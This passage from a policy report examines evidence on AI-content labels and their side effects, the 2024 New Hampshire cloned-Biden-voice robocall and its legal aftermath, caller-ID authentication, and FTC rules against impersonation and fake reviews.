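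More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants more often believed false claims illustrated with real photographs when labels were present. Altay and Gilardi looked for such a spillover with headlines and did not find one. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2026 policy brief by Bechmann and colleagues, along with several of these experiments, as raising doubts about labels.

People rely on labels even when they say they distrust them. In one group tested by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, a third of the posts were mislabeled or lacked a label they should have had, yet participants still relied on the labels when judging posts with AI pictures. In another group, every label was correct, but 67% of participants thought they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures. Three quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

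### A feed of 100 posts

To illustrate how these effects combine, suppose a feed has 50 true posts and 50 false ones. AI made the pictures in 30 of the false posts and 10 of the true ones, and the rest use real photographs. Without labels, a viewer believes half of the false posts and 70% of the true ones, and so judges 60 of the 100 posts correctly.

Suppose a platform labels some AI pictures, and labels the same share of them in true posts as in false ones. Suppose also that a label makes viewers 9 percentage points less likely to believe a post, whether or not it is true, and that viewers become 2 points more likely to believe unlabelled false posts but no more or less likely to believe unlabelled true ones.

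| Share of AI pictures with a label | False posts believed | True posts believed | Posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 25.0 | 35.0 | 60.0 |
| 10% | 25.7 | 34.9 | 59.2 |
| 50% | 24.4 | 34.6 | 60.2 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 34.2 | 61.2 |

At 10% coverage the viewer is worse off than with no labels, because three false posts lose 9 points of belief each while the other 47 gain 2 points each. The viewer breaks even when the platform labels about 42% of the AI pictures. This threshold depends heavily on the spillover, meaning the belief that unlabelled false posts gain. If they gained 1 point instead of 2, labelling about 24% would be enough, and with no spillover any coverage would help a little.

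The result also depends on which pictures get labels. If only honest people disclose, all 10 true posts with AI pictures carry a label and none of the 30 false ones do. A quarter of the AI pictures are then labeled, but the viewer judges only 58.1 posts correctly, the worst result of all.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

People who label their posts also seem to get less engagement. Carney, Riveros and Tully studied TikTok after it began requiring AI disclosures and found that posts with a disclosure got about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* Creators who disclose may differ from those who don't, but eight experiments by the same researchers support the view that disclosure itself lowers engagement.

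Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer reached a similar result by putting different labels on identical content. In Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Wessel says that engagement dropped substantially for content labelled as fully AI-generated and much less for content labelled as AI-enhanced. The drop was largest for emotional content. With a single "AI" label for both kinds, a photographer who used AI to tidy up a picture would therefore probably lose more engagement than with an "AI-enhanced" label.

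Other studies had different results. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes one in which disclosure increased engagement with short videos but lowered viewers' opinion of their quality. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites another in which labels did not significantly change how much people said they would engage. The results probably differ mostly because of the material, since a viewer may enjoy an AI cartoon but resent an AI tribute to a dead relative. The TikTok figures deserve the most weight because they record what people did in a real feed.

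Disclosure laws can hurt political candidates who obey them. Researchers at New York University reported in 2024 that AI disclaimers on ads for fictional candidates lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate behind the ad, mainly when the ad was an attack. Wittenberg and colleagues did not ask viewers what they thought of whoever had posted the pictures in their study, so their results can't confirm this. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups, half the participants said they would view a picture more negatively if it had an AI label, and some expected disclosure to make a company look less credible.

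This kind of penalty might deter campaigns from making deceptive ads at all, which would be a benefit of the law. But it could equally deter them from disclosing. A campaign that leaves out the disclaimer keeps its reputation unless someone notices, and no state seems to have fined a campaign for doing so.

### From surveys to real feeds

Most of these experiments made labels easier to notice than they are in a real feed. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning for at least five seconds before the video began. A platform's label is a few words beside the video, and on Instagram some labels appear only after a click. Some people in the survey by Wittenberg and colleagues said they had missed the banner at first, even though they had only one post to look at. The measured effects already include these people, but more would miss the banner while scrolling.

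The tasks also made participants more suspicious, because someone asked whether an event really took place will look for reasons to doubt it, while someone relaxing on a phone may never ask the question. The measured effects on belief are therefore probably larger than those in everyday use. The implied authenticity effect is harder to extrapolate. Participants in the label groups of the German study saw a label on a quarter of their posts. Many real users see fewer labels, and rarer labels might shape expectations less. But real users see a platform's labels for years, so they have time to learn that a missing label usually means nothing, or to start taking it as a sign that a post is authentic.

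None of the experiments on belief followed people beyond a single session. Labels may lose their effect as they become familiar, or gain one as viewers learn what they mean. The samples also leave out many of the people lawmakers worry about. The average participant in the German study was 31, and only 4 of the 877 were 65 or older.

A platform could settle much of this by hiding its AI labels from a random group of users for several months, then asking users with and without labels about fakes that circulated in that time. TikTok, Meta, X and YouTube could all run this test because they control who sees each label. Outside researchers have to build imitation feeds, which can measure first reactions to a label but not how years of partial labelling change what people trust.

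## The New Hampshire robocall and rules against deception itself

A disclosure duty works only if the speaker cooperates, and people who intend to deceive usually don't. Other laws punish the deception itself, whatever tool produced it. Several applied in January 2024, when robocalls using a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's presidential primary two days later. "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," the recording said, although voting in a primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November.

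Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, organised the calls. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, describes how he did it. He wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. On the Saturday before the primary he emailed it to an acquaintance who knew AI tools, and 76 minutes later he had two versions of the recording, made with software from ElevenLabs. The job cost $150. On Sunday evening a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

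Kramer told the company to display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. He had used a public filing, required by a disclosure law, to choose her and find her number. The filing, made to the Federal Election Commission, listed her as treasurer of a committee that was asking Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. The recording told people to call her number if they wanted no more calls. She spent that evening and the next day correcting the message for as many people as she could.

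He assured his acquaintance that nobody could trace a call with a false number. Investigators traced the calls by asking each company in the chain who had passed them to it. An industry group traced some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put them on the phone network. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer. In a subpoena reply dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls and 15 days after the vote, Life named Kramer and its sister company, Voice Broadcasting.

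### What Kramer and the companies paid

| Legal route | Result | Money | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC fine on Kramer | Order issued September 2024 | $6,000,000 | Nothing known; he refuses |
| FCC settlement with Lingo | Agreed August 2024 | $1,000,000 | Lingo agreed to four instalments |
| Criminal trial of Kramer | Acquitted June 2025 | None | None |
| Civil suit against Life and Voice Broadcasting | Settled May 2025 | None in the judgment | None known |
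| Civil suit against Kramer | Default judgment November 2025 | $22,500 | Nothing known; he refuses |

The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2024), issued on 8 February, confirmed that a cloned voice is an "artificial or prerecorded voice" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use one therefore need the recipient's consent unless an exemption applies. Existing rules also required the message to begin by naming whoever was responsible for it.

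The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids sending false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. He would have broken it just as clearly if he had used a human impressionist. The FCC set a base of $1,000 per call, doubled it because the conduct was deliberate and harmful, and multiplied it by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. The same rate for all 9,581 calls would have produced a fine of about $19 million.

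Kramer doesn't yet have to pay the FCC's fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines are not binding on their own, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. To collect a fine, the Justice Department must sue within five years and win a new trial, in which the defendant can have a jury and the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until then the unpaid sum earns no interest. The department has until September 2029 to sue Kramer and does not seem to have done so.

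New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate. He admitted organising the calls but testified that he had meant them as a warning about AI, "my one good deed this year", according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the state had held the primary in defiance of the national party, making it a meaningless straw poll. The jury acquitted him on all charges, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The verdict doesn't show which argument persuaded the jurors.

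The civic group League of Women Voters and three voters had meanwhile sued in federal court. The voters had all recognised the fake and voted anyway. They still won, because the law also covers attempts to intimidate voters and because the robocall broke rules that don't depend on anyone believing it. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), which the district judge adopted, set basic damages at $2,500 each and tripled them because Kramer had acted knowingly. It also recommended banning him nationwide from repeating the conduct.

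The ruling has limited value as precedent. Kramer never defended the suit, so the court took the factual allegations as true. It also assumed, without deciding, that private people can sue under the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidation. Kramer told the Associated Press he ignored the case because a jury had already acquitted him.

### A label on a call from a hidden caller

Requiring an AI notice would have added very little. New Hampshire already required prerecorded political messages to name the candidate or organisation behind them and whoever paid, which is more disclosure than saying that a voice is artificial. Kramer ignored that rule, and he would have left out an AI notice too, because it would have ruined the call. A marking hidden in the audio would have warned voters only if their phones or carriers had checked for it. It could have helped investigators identify the software,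 but Pindrop, a voice-security company, did that from the recording alone.

A simple labelling rule would still have some advantage, because a prosecutor would have to prove only that the voice was artificial and the notice missing, not what the caller intended or whether the primary was a real election. California's bot law is hard to use partly because it requires proof of intent. But New Hampshire also had a simple rule against knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from, and the federal court found Kramer liable under it. Enforcing any such rule also requires identifying the caller.

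Labels on honest calls might even make calls like Kramer's more convincing, because if campaigns routinely announced their AI voices, voters could take a call without an announcement as genuine. Nobody seems to have tested whether the implied authenticity effect extends to phone calls. In September 2024 the FCC published a proposal on AI-generated calls, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*. The agency's chair said the proposal would require callers to disclose an AI voice at the start of a call, but the agency does not appear to have adopted it. The rule could still be useful for lawful calls, where people may want to know that they are listening to a machine.

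### How carriers vouch for a number

Carriers can act before a phone rings. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which US phone companies generally had to install on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 2021, the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature. The signature includes a grade for how much the company knows about the caller:

- **A** means that it knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number.
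- **B** means that it knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C** means that it has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad.

The company receiving the call checks the signature and can use the grade to decide how far to trust the number. The grade doesn't block calls by itself, and it doesn't indicate whether the message is true.

Lingo gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls, according to the FCC's *Order* (2024). It had never checked whether Kramer had the right to use Sullivan's number. It relied on a certificate in which Life promised to check its own customers, and on 16 years of doing business with Life. Lingo was two steps removed from Kramer, who chose the number. On the facts Lingo admitted, a B would have been more accurate, but voters might well have received the calls anyway.

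The FCC first proposed fining Lingo $2 million, then settled for $1 million and stricter checks. One FCC commissioner thought Lingo's reliance on Life's promise was not unreasonable, because the agency "has never required a higher standard". His objection was fair, since Lingo was paying for a duty the rules had described only vaguely. But an A grade is worthless if a carrier can award it on the word of the customer it is supposed to check.

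National figures on the system's effect are mixed. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, but this count includes legal calls such as appointment reminders. Over the same period, complaints about unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fell by more than half. Some of that drop may be due to people giving up on complaining, scammers moving to text messages, or better blocking software. None of these figures isolates the effect of authentication. Calls can also lose their signatures on older parts of the network, and the New Hampshire calls received the highest grade despite showing a false number.

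Authentication probably helps more with tracing calls than with filtering them, because it records which company put a call on the network. The FCC can then threaten to let other carriers block that company's traffic. On 6 February 2024, it told carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not curb illegal calls within 48 hours. A carrier cannot stay in business if no other carrier will connect to it, so this threat can work faster than a fine.

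### The FTC's rules on fakes

The FTC polices a wider range of commercial deception. In a comment to the FCC about AI and phone calls, the FTC said it would use all its existing tools against AI harms. Its main tool, the general ban on deceptive business practices, covers new tricks without a new law. But since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has had trouble getting refunds for victims unless it can also show a breach of a specific rule. It has therefore written specific rules, which also allow civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

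The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a business or government body in commerce. The FTC brought five cases under it in the first year. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers a scammer who pretends to be a bank, whether by cloned voice, fake letterhead or ordinary phone call. It would not have covered Kramer, who imitated an individual for political ends. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI, but it does not seem to have finalized the extension. Reported losses to impostor scams rose from about $2.7 billion in 2023 to about $2.95 billion in 2024. The rule was new and many scammers are abroad, so the rise is weak evidence of its eventual effect, but there is no sign yet of a large drop.

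The FTC's rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bans selling or buying fake followers for commercial purposes if the seller or buyer knew, or should have known, that they were fake. In December 2025 the FTC warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule. The ban on fake followers builds on the case of Devumi, a follower-selling company that helped inspire California's bot bill. Its owner settled with the FTC in 2019 for $2.5 million, of which he had to pay only $250,000. The FTC brought that case under an older and more general law than California's bot law, which has produced no known case.

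NGL Labs ran an app that let teenagers collect anonymous messages from their friends. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney alleged that the company itself sent users computer-generated messages, such as "are you straight?", that seemed to come from people they knew. It then sold them a subscription, for up to $9.99 a week, by promising to reveal the sender. The company agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging to under-18s. A notice that some messages came from software would have destroyed the business model, so here too the company would probably have broken a labelling rule as well. In September 2025 the government sued the maker of Sendit, a similar app, over similar allegations.

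The FTC has been less consistent about companies that only supply the tools. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed reviews from very little input, and barred it from offering a review generator. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, finding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. People who post fake reviews are still liable, but the FTC must now pursue them individually when it might have pursued their supplier instead.

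### Too late, and only for culprits within reach

Punishment for deception comes after the harm. The FCC issued its fine eight months after the primary, and before the vote New Hampshire's Democrats had only Sullivan, reporters and officials to tell them the call was fake. The threat of a fine is supposed to deter such calls in the first place, but it did not deter Kramer. In 2023 the FCC had already fined two other political operatives, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, more than $5 million for robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020. By Perkins Coie's count, Kramer's fine was the agency's third action against political robocalls since the 2020 election. People who see that he has so far paid nothing may not be much deterred either.

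Enforcing these rules also requires finding the culprit. Kramer was unusually easy to find, because he used American companies that kept records and answered subpoenas, and the acquaintance he had paid went to the press. If he had worked from a country that doesn't cooperate with US investigators, they would probably have traced the calls no further than a foreign phone company. American regulators could still have pressed the US carrier that let the calls in, but they could not have put the caller on trial.

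### Anonymous speakers and the hunt for the culprit

Rules against deception don't affect most anonymous speakers. Someone who calls voters from a withheld number to criticise the governor, in her own voice, breaks no caller-ID law, because federal law lets callers hide their numbers and punishes only false ones sent with bad intent. Margaret McIntyre's leaflets would not have broken any of the FTC's rules. But New Hampshire's requirement to name the sender of a recorded political message also applies to truthful messages. It is close to the kind of rule that the Supreme Court rejected for leaflets, although recorded calls intrude on people at home in a way that leaflets don't.

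The settlement with Life and Voice Broadcasting also gives the companies a reason to reject lawful political messages. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) requires an employee to listen to and approve every recorded message before any call goes out. If the employee finds a false number or an "intimidating, threatening, or coercive" message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client in future and alert the authorities. A recording that warns tenants of eviction if a ballot measure passes could frighten people and still be lawful political argument. The companies risk contempt of court if the employee approves it, but only the loss of a client if the employee rejects it.

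Tracing is the greatest danger to anonymity, because investigators use the same subpoenas whether the suspect turns out to be guilty or innocent. In New Hampshire, they had good evidence before they asked for any names. Sullivan could prove that the number was hers and that she had not made the calls, and the White House confirmed that Biden had not recorded the message. Accusations that an account is a bot usually come with weaker evidence, so Lamo and Calo's hypothetical critic is in more danger of being identified than an honest caller.

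That protection weakens when the supposed victim is lying. If a whistleblower secretly records a mayor, the mayor could call the recording a deepfake and ask prosecutors to find out who made it. Courts could guard against this by requiring evidence that the recording is false before they order anyone to name its source, as New Jersey's courts already do for online defamation. That evidence would have to come from the recording itself or from someone other than the mayor.
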